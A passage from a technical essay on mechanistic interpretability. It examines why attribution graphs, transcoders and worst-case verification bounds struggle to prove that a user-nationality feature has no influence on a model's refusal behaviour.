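Suppression can also make a feature's largest weights a poor guide to when it fires. The newline feature that Turner and colleagues studied in their one-layer model fires strongly only on line breaks, and its 50 highest activations all occur in repeated declarations in computer code. But its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and the newline token's weight is one of many small positive ones, so the largest weights would suggest that the feature detects a token's position.

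The position weights matter little, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel. Their sum never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to turn on. The feature gets its main positive input from attention to earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public". Spaces and other whitespace tokens receive about as much of this input as newlines do, but their direct weights are strongly negative, so the feature needs more attention input to turn on at those tokens.

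Suppose, for illustration, that the newline feature fires only when its pre-activation reaches 3, and that attention contributes 4 in a passage of code. A newline token with a direct weight of 0.1 brings the pre-activation to 4.1, so the feature fires. A space with a direct weight of −2 brings it to 2, so the feature stays off. If the graph omits edges weaker than 0.5, it would have no edge from the newline token to the newline feature, even though replacing a space with a newline raises the pre-activation by 2.1.

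The comparison works because each position holds exactly one token, so a token's effect is relative to the other tokens that could have been there. Nationalities may behave similarly. If the feature for Brazilian users has a weight near zero to B, while the features for most other nationalities have strongly negative weights, the model will refuse Brazilians more often than others, and the graph would be missing the edge for the group that the model treats worst.

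### Thresholds as noise filters

Thresholds also support the developer's inference, because they remove small contributions completely. When C is off, B's pre-activation is −1, and its margin (the distance to its threshold) is 1.5. A's contribution of 0.30 covers only a fifth of that margin, so it has no effect on B's activation or on anything later that depends on it. In a chain of features, a weak signal likewise stops at the first feature that stays off, which is a good reason to expect most of the tiny contributions in the twelve-layer example to disappear. But if B is already on, A's 0.30 passes through in full.

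Models that compute with features in superposition need this filtering. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies threshold units that read many features stored in the same d dimensions. With k features active, the interference at one unit is typically about √(k/d), and an error occurs when it exceeds the unit's margin. For 30 active features of strength 1, pointing in random directions in a 768-dimensional stream, the typical interference is about 0.20. If the interference is normally distributed and every inactive feature has a margin of 0.5, about 140 of a layer's 24,576 features will turn on by mistake at each token. With a margin of 1, the whole layer will have about one such error every 200 tokens.

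Doubling the margin therefore makes errors much rarer, as long as the interference is random. But errors can come in clusters. Li and colleagues consider units that detect every possible pair of features, with thresholds halfway between one feature and two. When active features are very rare, it takes about twice as many dimensions to bring the expected number of errors close to zero as to make it likely that there are none. This is because many units read the same features, so even if the thresholds work on nearly every input, a rare combination of features can cause many errors at once.

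In a deep network, interference could also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network can prevent this by alternating between computation layers and error-correction layers, which return the same features with less interference. Without correction, their bound on the error might grow exponentially with depth. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses a related strategy, keeping incorrect values so small that a ReLU removes them with high probability.

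These proofs show that such networks can exist, but real models may work differently. Hänni and colleagues assume that features are either present or absent and that few are present at once, and their result for deep networks allows errors on a negligible fraction of inputs. The formulas also describe very large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that one of them contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output, which is weak evidence that a real model corrects errors.

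The theory is also limited for the developer because these proofs don't guarantee that A's contribution is harmless when B is close to its threshold. A threshold removes small contributions or lets them through regardless of what they mean.

### How wide are the margins?

The argument from noise filtering is only as good as B's margin on the inputs that matter. The closest measurements come from sparse autoencoders, which use the same activation functions as transcoders. Huang and colleagues sorted active features by how far their scores lay above the selection boundary and counted how many dropped out after a paraphrase:

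- Of those less than 0.16 above the boundary, 94.1% dropped out.
- Of those between about 0.9 and 1.3 above it, 44.7% dropped out.
- Of those more than about 4.5 above it, 0.6% dropped out.

Wide margins therefore protect features against ordinary changes of wording, and narrow ones offer almost no protection. But a paraphrase changes many inputs to a feature at once, so these figures don't show how often a single weak connection would change whether a feature is active. They also cover features that were on, whereas the developer mostly wants to know whether B will stay off.

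*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined the pre-activations of features that had been active earlier in a text and then dropped out. When the features dropped out, about 80% of these pre-activations were close to zero and only a few were clearly negative, so a modest positive contribution might reactivate some of these features. This also suggests that strong suppression is not the usual reason features drop out, although a suppressing input that cancels a positive one would also leave the pre-activation near zero.

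When Huang and colleagues trained with a penalty on small gaps at the selection boundary, the share of examples with a gap below 0.01 fell from 54% to about 27%. But the reconstruction error quadrupled, the share of features that ever fired fell from 97% to 73%, and the features became less stable under paraphrase. A different penalty trained the features active on the original text to rank above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This made the rarer features more stable with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. But it did not widen the gaps, so a small push could still change which features were active.

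## Routes of influence that the weights leave out

Even if every weight and every chain of weights from A to B came to exactly zero, A could still affect B in the original model. The developer's fourth premise was that the graph contains every route. To see what the graph omits, one can write out everything that enters B's pre-activation at a token:

u_B = e_B · (embedding + attention outputs + transcoder outputs + reconstruction errors) / s + bias

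Here s is the factor by which normalisation divides the stream before B reads it. The virtual weight from A to B covers only what A adds to the transcoder outputs at that token, with s held constant. A can also change the attention outputs, the reconstruction errors and s, but not the embedding.

### Signals that attention carries between tokens

An attention head decides how much weight to give each token up to the present one. It then multiplies those tokens' streams by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted result to the present stream. Write O for the matrix and α for the weight on a token where A is active. Through this one head, A contributes to B at the present token

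z_A × α × (e_B · O d_A)

The product in brackets is the same for every input, like a virtual weight, but α depends on the input.

In the worked example, d_A is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and e_B is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8). Suppose a head copies the second coordinate of an earlier token's stream into the third coordinate of the current token's stream. It turns d_A into (0, 0, 0.8), whose dot product with e_B is 0.64. If A's activation is 5 and the head's attention weight on A's token is 0.5, A adds 5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.6 to B's pre-activation, which rises from −1 to 0.6 and turns B on. The virtual weight of 0.06 does not contribute, because A and B are at different tokens.

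Part of the influence between two features at the same token also passes through attention, because heads attend to the token they are writing to as well as to other tokens (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

The developer could compute the bracketed product for every head, but Ameisen and colleagues see two obstacles to building global weights this way. The developer would need to understand when each head attends to which token, and would also need to account for heads that act in sequence, where one head moves information that another has written. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and B. If there are ten such layers with 16 heads each, and a signal can also skip any layer, there are 17^10 routes, or about two trillion. An attribution graph adds up all these routes using the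 attention weights measured on its prompt, so the total is valid only for that prompt.

### Influence on where attention goes

An attribution graph takes the attention weights as given, so it omits any influence that A has on the weights themselves. A head calculates a score for each pair of tokens from the present stream x_q and the other token's stream x_k:

score = x_q · W x_k

W is another fixed matrix. Both streams are sums of what features and other parts of the model have written, so the score includes a term for every pair of features with one at each token. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. A can therefore redirect attention without writing anything that B reads, and the size of its effect depends on which features are active at the other token.

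Suppose that at the start of the reply, a head divides its attention between two earlier tokens. The first carries feature C's signal about weapons and would add 2.0 to B if it received all the attention, while the second adds nothing. If their scores are equal, each token gets half the attention, so B's pre-activation is −1 + 1.0 = 0 and B is off. If A is active at the start of the reply and adds 2 to the first token's score, that token's share rises to e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, so the head adds 1.76 and B turns on at 0.76. The attribution graph for this prompt would have an edge from C to B and none from A to B, although B would be off without A.

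Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" token, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on and just after the letter B, but it leaves out how the model identified 1945, the year listed under B, as the correct answer.

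Kamath and colleagues partly address this by expanding each attention score into its pairs of features and ranking the pairs by size. In the first example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward favoured names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only within the score calculation of selected heads (roughly 3% to 10% of all heads). The information available for those heads to carry was unchanged, yet the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is direct evidence that a feature can change a model's answer purely by changing where attention goes.

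A second experiment is closer to the developer's problem. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from rather similar features on the word "banana". The main difference was which heads carried that input. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set when it did not. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads' scores, without changing the prompt, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A model could compare a user's nationality with the subject of a request in the same way. Nationality would then determine which signal reaches B without being part of that signal.

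The remedy has several gaps for someone trying to establish an absence:

- It explains scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A could direct attention to one token by lowering the scores of the rest, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such effects.
- To avoid the exponential number of routes, they used sparse autoencoders on the stream instead of transcoders. Effects through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the results may hold only for the prompt they studied.
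- In the multiple-choice example, they found that heads attend to "correct answer" features, but reconstruction errors hid much of what activates those features.

The term for a particular pair of features has a fixed weight, so the developer could in principle look for A's influence on attention across all inputs. But that would mean checking A's weight with each of millions of possible partners in every head. Experiments that hold attention patterns fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues' standard ones do, can't detect this route.

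### Normalisation

Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, so anything that makes the stream larger shrinks what every feature contributes to B, including features that have no connection to A.

With C at 2 and A off, C adds 1.88 to B's pre-activation, bringing it to 0.88. If s is 1 in this case, it would have to rise by 25% to bring B down to its threshold of 0.5, so that C adds only 1.5. If what A writes is perpendicular to both e_B and the rest of the stream, it would have to be about 76% as long as the rest of the stream to raise s that much. A contribution one-tenth as long as the rest of the stream would raise s by only 0.5% and lower B's pre-activation from 0.88 to 0.87.

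A single feature is therefore unlikely to have much effect through normalisation unless B is already very near its threshold, but many features together could have a large one. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models, including their 18-layer one, the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer. Other researchers have suggested that this growth is useful because it lets a layer drown out old information by writing new information at a larger magnitude. If a mention of nationality leads a group of features to write strongly, everything written earlier loses some of its effect on B.

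### Reconstruction error as a carrier

Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are shares of squared length, as is usual for this measure, the error vector is typically about 34% as long as the true output in the first model and 47% in the second. These figures are averages, and errors can vary widely within one model. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports errors in the image generator FLUX.1 of 4% to 23% for the part that processes the image and 0.1% to 2.9% for the part that processes the text.

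The error is the difference MLP(x) − TC(x). Both terms depend on the stream, so the error can change when A changes the stream. Suppose C is at 1.4 and the direct weight from A to B is zero. Without A, B's pre-activation is 0.316 and B is off. Now suppose an MLP layer between A and B responds to A in a way that its transcoder fails to reproduce, and the missing part adds 0.3 to B's pre-activation. The pre-activation rises to 0.616, so A turns B on in the original model even though no chain of features connects them.

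An attribution graph can't show this route. It includes the errors as nodes with edges to later features, but those nodes have no incoming edges. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that the replacement model reproduces the original exactly on a fixed prompt because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. The developer would see that an error contributed 0.3 to B, but not that A was responsible.

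A large share of the influence on the output can start at error nodes. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence traced back to the input tokens through cross-layer features, and the other 39% began at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders on the same prompt, only 37% traced back to the tokens.

In their most relevant example, a user asked for an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal-related features. They suggest this happened because the prompt was so unlike the transcoder's training text. A request written in an unusual dialect or a mixture of languages might cause the same problem, and it might also reveal the user's nationality.

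### Does the replacement model respond like the original?

The usual way to answer this is to compare the two models' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues got the 50% match on the most likely next token from a deliberately hard test, which included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. On the prompts in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original 98.7% of the time. The two results are hard to compare because the second study used a much narrower set of prompts. Neither result shows whether the replacement reaches its answers the same way the original does.

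Perturbing the model tests this more directly. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects their replacement model predicted with the actual effects. One layer after a change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and both worsened over later layers. Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of later effects and much worse at predicting their size. The researchers suspect that the errors in size arise because the replacement model treats normalisation as constant.

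Even with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the replacement model can miss considerable influence. If the original's response has length 1, a part of length 0.6 is perpendicular to the predicted response. If B's encoder vector e_B pointed along that part, the replacement model would predict no change in B, while B's pre-activation in the original would change by 0.6 times the length of e_B. The change would be much smaller for an encoder vector in a random direction, but B's direction is not random with respect to nationality if the model has learned to connect the two.

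The true effect of A on B equals the effect in the replacement model plus the discrepancy between the models. If the replacement model shows no effect, the discrepancy is the whole effect. To conclude that the influence is also absent from the original model, the developer would need a limit on that discrepancy for this pair of features on every input the claim covers, and an average fidelity score doesn't provide one.

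The newest measurements are less encouraging than the 0.8 figure. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of MLP layers and their transcoders. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. For one transcoder of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity with the MLP's Jacobian was only about 0.3. Practically all of this came from features that closely match single neurons, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. The 0.8 figure may be higher partly because a perturbation also travels unchanged along the residual stream, which makes the two models' responses more alike, whereas the Jacobian comparison isolates the MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions, so a low score doesn't prove that the transcoder would get A's effect on B wrong.

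In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether transcoders copy their layers or compensate for each other's mistakes. They trained transcoders for all four MLP layers of a small language model to preserve its final predictions. During training, some received the original model's stream and others a stream that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A perfect copy of an MLP layer would work equally well with either input.

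The best transcoders trained on the original stream raised the model's loss by only 0.18 when tested on that stream, but transcoders of this kind raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's errors. Those trained with the errors did badly on the original stream. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, although their combined errors still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoders to reconstruct each layer's output, which should limit this kind of compensation, so theirs may avoid the largest failures.

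Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to split the model's own weight matrices, including those in attention, into small pieces. This raised the loss by a similar amount, 0.32 to 0.42, in all three kinds of test. However, pieces that the method identifies as unimportant on a given input can still influence the output. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to remove those pieces, the model's predictions had changed moderately after 20 search steps and bore little relation to the original after 160.

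### Transcoders that take a different route

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately and still get the cause wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

On varied data, a transcoder learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated example, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this example and produced the whole answer. Training favours such a feature because it replaces three active features with one. The features for the three separate inputs shifted so that they no longer activated on the repeated example.

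In the original network, the first input alone determines the first output, even on the repeated example. But the transcoder's feature for the first input is off on that example and appears to have no influence there. Something similar could happen with a stock phrase that reveals a user's nationality. If the phrase is common in the training text, the transcoder might have a feature for the whole phrase, and A would stay off even though the original model processes nationality as usual.

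Olah found that penalising differences between the two Jacobians largely removed the memorised feature, though it left some other features slightly distorted. He does not recommend forcing a perfect match in real models, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that a transcoder should ignore. He also asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a layer's computation entirely, as in the two-layer logic network from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. When the researchers cut the link between the layers in the original network, it could no longer compute the answer, so the network did rely on the step that the transcoder skipped.

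Readers of the study questioned whether this matters. One pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole function. The researchers answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original solved the task, and the original used two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than true and false. The researchers thought the test worthwhile but replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as with different methods for multiplying two numbers.

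In the developer's case, a replacement model that matched the original on every input would be enough to predict who gets refused, but not to establish whether A causes the refusals, because setting A by hand may create a state that no input produces.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B as it completed a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The researchers concede that the cross-layer version could be the right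 one. But a developer who used only that version would have found no edge from the verb-list features to the output, because it lacked those features.

One proposed fix is to use a separate training penalty for each layer. Writing equally strongly to four layers would then incur four times the penalty of writing to one, instead of about twice as it does now. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers.

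## Worst-case bounds that would prove a lack of influence

A worst-case bound is a proved limit on influence that holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. If the developer had a small enough limit on how much the nationality feature A can influence the declining feature B, they would no longer need to worry about untested prompts in that set. Such a limit is easiest to derive for a simplified replacement model in which attention, normalisation and reconstruction errors stay fixed and all features use ReLU.

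### Adding up absolute weights

Run this model twice on the same input, once with A set to a and once with A set to a′, and let everything downstream respond. Three facts limit how far B can move between the two runs:

- A feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of earlier activations, plus terms that are the same in both runs. Its change is therefore at most the sum of the changes in those earlier activations, each multiplied by its weight, with all minus signs removed.
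- ReLU never enlarges a difference, so |ReLU(u′) − ReLU(u)| ≤ |u′ − u|.
- Features in A's own layer and in earlier layers don't change at all.

Let c_F be a limit on how far feature F's pre-activation can move per unit of change in A. Working forwards from A's layer, the first two facts give

c_F = |V_AF| + (the sum of c_M × |V_MF| over all features M between A and F)

Each c_M has a formula of the same kind. Substituting these formulas until only weights remain leaves one term for every path from A to F, which is the product of the absolute weights along that path. With |V| for the table of virtual weights without their minus signs,

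|change in u_B| ≤ |a′ − a| × the (A, B) entry of |V| + |V|² + |V|³ + …

The bound just proved is the formula for total influence in a linear network, with each weight replaced by its absolute value. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) gives a general version of the recursion, called AutoLip, which applies to any network in which each operation can enlarge a change by at most some fixed factor.

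Suppose A has a direct weight of 0.01 to B, a single intermediate feature has a weight of 0.04 from A and 0.04 to B, and A's activation never exceeds 20. The bound is then

20 × (0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04) = 0.232

If B is off with a margin of 0.5, no setting of A can turn it on. All three weights are below a cut-off of 0.05, so the graph has no edges. But the proof uses the exact weights, which the builder of the graph discarded. Someone who knew only that each weight was below 0.05 would get a bound of 20 × (0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05) = 1.05, which is more than twice the margin, so they couldn't rule out A turning B on.

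Now suppose there are 400 such intermediate features instead of one. The bound becomes

20 × (0.01 + 400 × 0.04 × 0.04) = 13

The bound of 13 is 26 times the margin, so we can't use it to tell whether A influences B. If all 400 features responded and their signs were random, the indirect effects would typically add up to about 0.64, which is enough to turn B on. If only five responded, the typical total would be about 0.07, which is too small. The bound is 13 in both cases. Similarly, the bound in the twelve-layer example would equal the total for signs that agree, whatever the actual signs were.

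The bound ignores the signs of the paths because opposing paths do not reliably cancel. In the earlier example, with paths of +0.40 and −0.40, the bound is 0.80 per unit of A. This is twice the actual worst case of 0.40, which occurs when something else blocks the negative path.

One can recover some of this loss because a ReLU feature always passes on a change multiplied by some number between 0 and 1. If every indirect path has one intermediate feature, B can rise by at most the direct effect plus the effects of the positive paths. In the example with two paths, this gives exactly 0.40. If half of the 400 paths are negative, it lowers the bound from 13 to 6.6, which is still useless. With longer paths, the worst choice of numbers for one layer depends on the choices for the others, and finding the worst combination is a hard search problem.

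### What a proof about the original model needs

The figure of 0.232 relies on several things that the simplified model takes for granted. To prove that A can't switch B on in the original model, the developer also needs:

1. a limit on A's activation that holds for every input;
2. a limit on how many intermediate features can respond;
3. known margins for B and, with JumpReLU, for every feature on the way;
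4. a limit on how far A can change attention and normalisation;
5. a limit on how far A can change the reconstruction errors.

A's highest activation in a collection of texts doesn't count as a limit, but the architecture often supplies one. Layer normalisation rescales the stream so that its length is never more than √d, where d is the number of dimensions. (Each layer then applies a learned gain and offset, which one can fold into the encoder vector and the bias.) Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths,

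z_A ≤ (length of e_A) × √d + bias

whenever the right-hand side is positive. In GPT-2 small, √768 is about 27.7. If A's encoder vector has length 0.8 and its bias is −2.2, A can't exceed 20 on any text whatsoever. Anyone can calculate this limit today for a transcoder that reads the normalised stream. It is a generous limit, because A would reach 20 only if the whole stream pointed along its encoder vector, and perhaps no text makes that happen. Without normalisation there may be no simple limit of this kind. A one-layer model is an exception, because its attention only averages vectors from a finite list.

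The bound of 13 assumes that all 400 intermediates pass on A's signal. If at most nine of them could respond, the bound would be 0.488, just below B's margin. TopK transcoders allow at most k features per layer to be active at a token. With k at 32 and the same 32 features selected in both runs, the bound is 1.22, which is far below 13 but still above B's margin. If A also changes which features are selected, the bound rises further, because a newly selected feature jumps from zero to its full score.

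JumpReLU transcoders have no hard limit on the number of active features. The 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues has about five active features per layer on average, which would be low enough here, but fifty could still be active at once on an unusual token.

Margins can replace a limit on the number of active intermediate features. A adds at most 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 to each intermediate feature's pre-activation, so a feature that is more than 0.8 below its threshold stays off and passes nothing on. On an input where five of the 400 features are on and the other 395 are off by that margin, the bound falls to 20 × (0.01 + 5 × 0.0016) = 0.36, which is low enough for the proof to succeed.

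With JumpReLU, the developer also needs the margins to rule out jumps at the thresholds. If the thresholds are 1, each intermediate feature that jumps can add another 0.04 to B. The bound rises from 0.232 to 0.272 with one intermediate feature, and from 13 to 29 with 400.

The developer can measure all these margins for any one input by running the model on it. A guarantee for every input is probably impossible, because a feature that is on for some texts and off for others is likely to come close to its threshold on at least one text. A realistic proof would cover a restricted set of inputs, and the developer would have to show the margins are wide enough throughout that set.

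### Limits on attention and reconstruction error

A's contribution through one attention head can't exceed A's activation times |e_B · O d_A|, where O is the head's fixed matrix, because the head's attention weights add up to 1. In the earlier example of a head that carried A's signal to B, this limit is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, twice A's actual contribution.

A can also redirect attention. Since a head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads, redirecting its attention can change B by no more than the difference between the largest and smallest of those values. In the earlier example of redirected attention, the two tokens had values of 2.0 and 0, so the limit is 2.0, and the actual change was 0.76. Such limits exist for all inputs if the heads read normalised streams, but the developer would have to add them up over every head in the layers between A and B, including sequences of heads,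 and the total would soon exceed any plausible margin.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) derives much sharper limits on a single head's output along any chosen direction, such as B's encoder vector. Ataei tested them on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of about 20 tokens, and let every token that the head reads move by a fixed fraction of its length. The test measured how far each limit exceeded the worst case found by a search, as a percentage of the full range over which the head's output could vary. This excess was at most 10% in every case when tokens could move by 0.1% of their length, but in only 24% of cases when they could move by 2%.

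Switching on a feature is probably a bigger change than 2%. If a hundred active features added equally long vectors in perpendicular directions, each vector would be 10% as long as their sum. The method also covers only one head at a time, and Ataei leaves chains of layers to future work.

The developer can efficiently compute the exact worst case for a head if each token can only be swapped for others on a given list, such as "Brazil" for "Norway". But after the first layer, one swapped token can change the streams of all the tokens that follow it, so the list of possible streams soon becomes too long to manage.

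Normalisation needs a similar limit. If A writes a vector of length p and the rest of the stream has length r, the normalising factor changes by at most the fraction p/r. The developer would need a lower limit on r that holds for every input in the set.

The hardest condition to meet is the one on reconstruction errors. In the example with one intermediate feature, the bound of 0.232 leaves 0.268 of B's margin. If A's decoder vector has length one, A writes a vector of length 20 when it is fully on. The resulting changes in the reconstruction errors must then add no more than 0.268 in total to B's pre-activation. If B's encoder vector also has length one, an error vector 1.3% as long as the vector A wrote could use up the remaining margin.

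Average fidelity figures can't rule this out for any particular input. Normalisation limits the outputs of both the MLP layer and the transcoder, so the error is also limited, but that limit would be far too large to prove a lack of influence.

### Exact answers take too long

The developer could try to avoid loose bounds by finding the exact worst case. This would mean checking whether the set contains any input for which B is off when A is at 0 but on when A is at 20. This is a standard problem in neural network verification, a field that develops programs to prove statements about every input in a region or find a counterexample.

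Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Verification is easy if one knows which ReLUs are on, because the network is then linear, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is more than 10¹²⁰ for the 400 intermediate features.

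*Reluplex* also introduced an algorithm that considers both states of a ReLU only when necessary, and in practice it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could verify. A single transcoder layer for GPT-2 small has about 80 times as many features as each of these networks has ReLUs.

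The problem is still hard if one asks how large the influence can be instead of whether there is any. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that approximating it is also hard, even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

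Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, examined whether the problem becomes manageable when the network has few inputs or few layers. The obvious method is to list every region of input space within which the network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers of weights and n neurons per hidden layer, this takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

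n^((ℓ − 1)d)

They proved that no method can do essentially better on all networks, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. For one transcoder layer of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features and 768 inputs, the formula gives a number with more than 3,000 digits.

Attention makes the worst case harder to compute. Ataei proved that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if each coordinate of the streams can vary within a range. Once the attention scores can change by a fixed amount, no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation.

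All these results concern the hardest networks of each size. A particular trained model could be much easier, as the aircraft networks were, and the developer needs an answer for only one pair of features. Still, a method that worked well on small models might become unusable on a larger one, and nobody could predict when that would happen.

### Fast answers are too loose

The verification methods that need the least compute calculate lower and upper bounds on each quantity in the network, layer by layer. These interval methods are sound, but they don't account for different quantities depending on the same input. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. The absolute path sum is loose for a similar reason, since it treats every path as changing B in the same direction, even if no input makes them do so.

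The looseness grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which they could find nearly the true Lipschitz constant by searching a grid of inputs. They compared it with AutoLip, applied to whole layers, and with SeqLip, a refinement that takes account of how poorly successive layers line up:

| Layers | Found by grid search | SeqLip bound | AutoLip bound |
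|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

With four layers, the AutoLip bound is about five times too high. With ten, it is more than a thousand times too high, and SeqLip's is still about 140 times too high. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, AutoLip gave a bound of 36 million and SeqLip gave 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux could not tell how far these were from the true value, because AlexNet has too many inputs for a grid search. A developer who gets a bound of 13 for A and B likewise can't tell whether the influence is strong or the method has overestimated it.

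In Ataei's experiments on single GPT-2 attention heads, interval limits overshot the worst case by 5.7 to 19 times the entire range of the head's output. Linear bound propagation, which encloses each operation between two straight lines, did much better, but its typical overshoot was still 4 to 22 times that of Ataei's method. Linear bound propagation took about a hundredth of a second per head, while Ataei's method typically took 22 seconds for a head reading five tokens and more than six minutes for one reading thirteen.

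According to Ataei, much of the looseness comes from bounding one operation at a time, because the worst cases of the separate operations add up even if no single input produces them all. For example, layer normalisation computes a variance, and for small disturbances of the stream in GPT-2 small, bounding the squared coordinates one by one overstates the disturbance's own contribution to that variance by a factor of 767. For whole blocks of the model, linear bound propagation typically overstated the nonlinear part of the response more than a hundredfold.

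### Proofs built on an interpretation

General-purpose verifiers don't use any knowledge of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using such knowledge. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so most of its attention goes to the largest, which it copies to the output.

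Each proof gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. This makes the guarantee global, unlike most verification results, which cover a small region around a chosen input. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving such a minimum. Three of them illustrate the trade-off:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
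| Split the model into its separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the interpretation of the head | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof avoids running the model on most inputs. Gross and colleagues showed that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made up of the same numbers. Running the model on every input was possible only because the task is tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about six billion billion possible four-token prompts.

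One part of these proofs resembles what the developer wants to do with feature A. A number's position in the list has almost no effect on the model, and deleting the main position-dependent part of the attention calculation left accuracy practically unchanged. Gross and colleagues still had to account for position in their proofs, so they assumed that the four numbers came in whatever order was worst for the model. They also assumed worst-case values for everything else that their interpretation did not explain.

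That approach fails when many small unexplained parts combine. The table that determines the head's attention has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only this pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors would combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guaranteed accuracy useless.

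They identify this compounding of "structureless" errors as a key obstacle, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in real networks. The weights below a graph's cut-off are this kind of unexplained remainder, so even if they are harmless in total, there may be no short proof of that.

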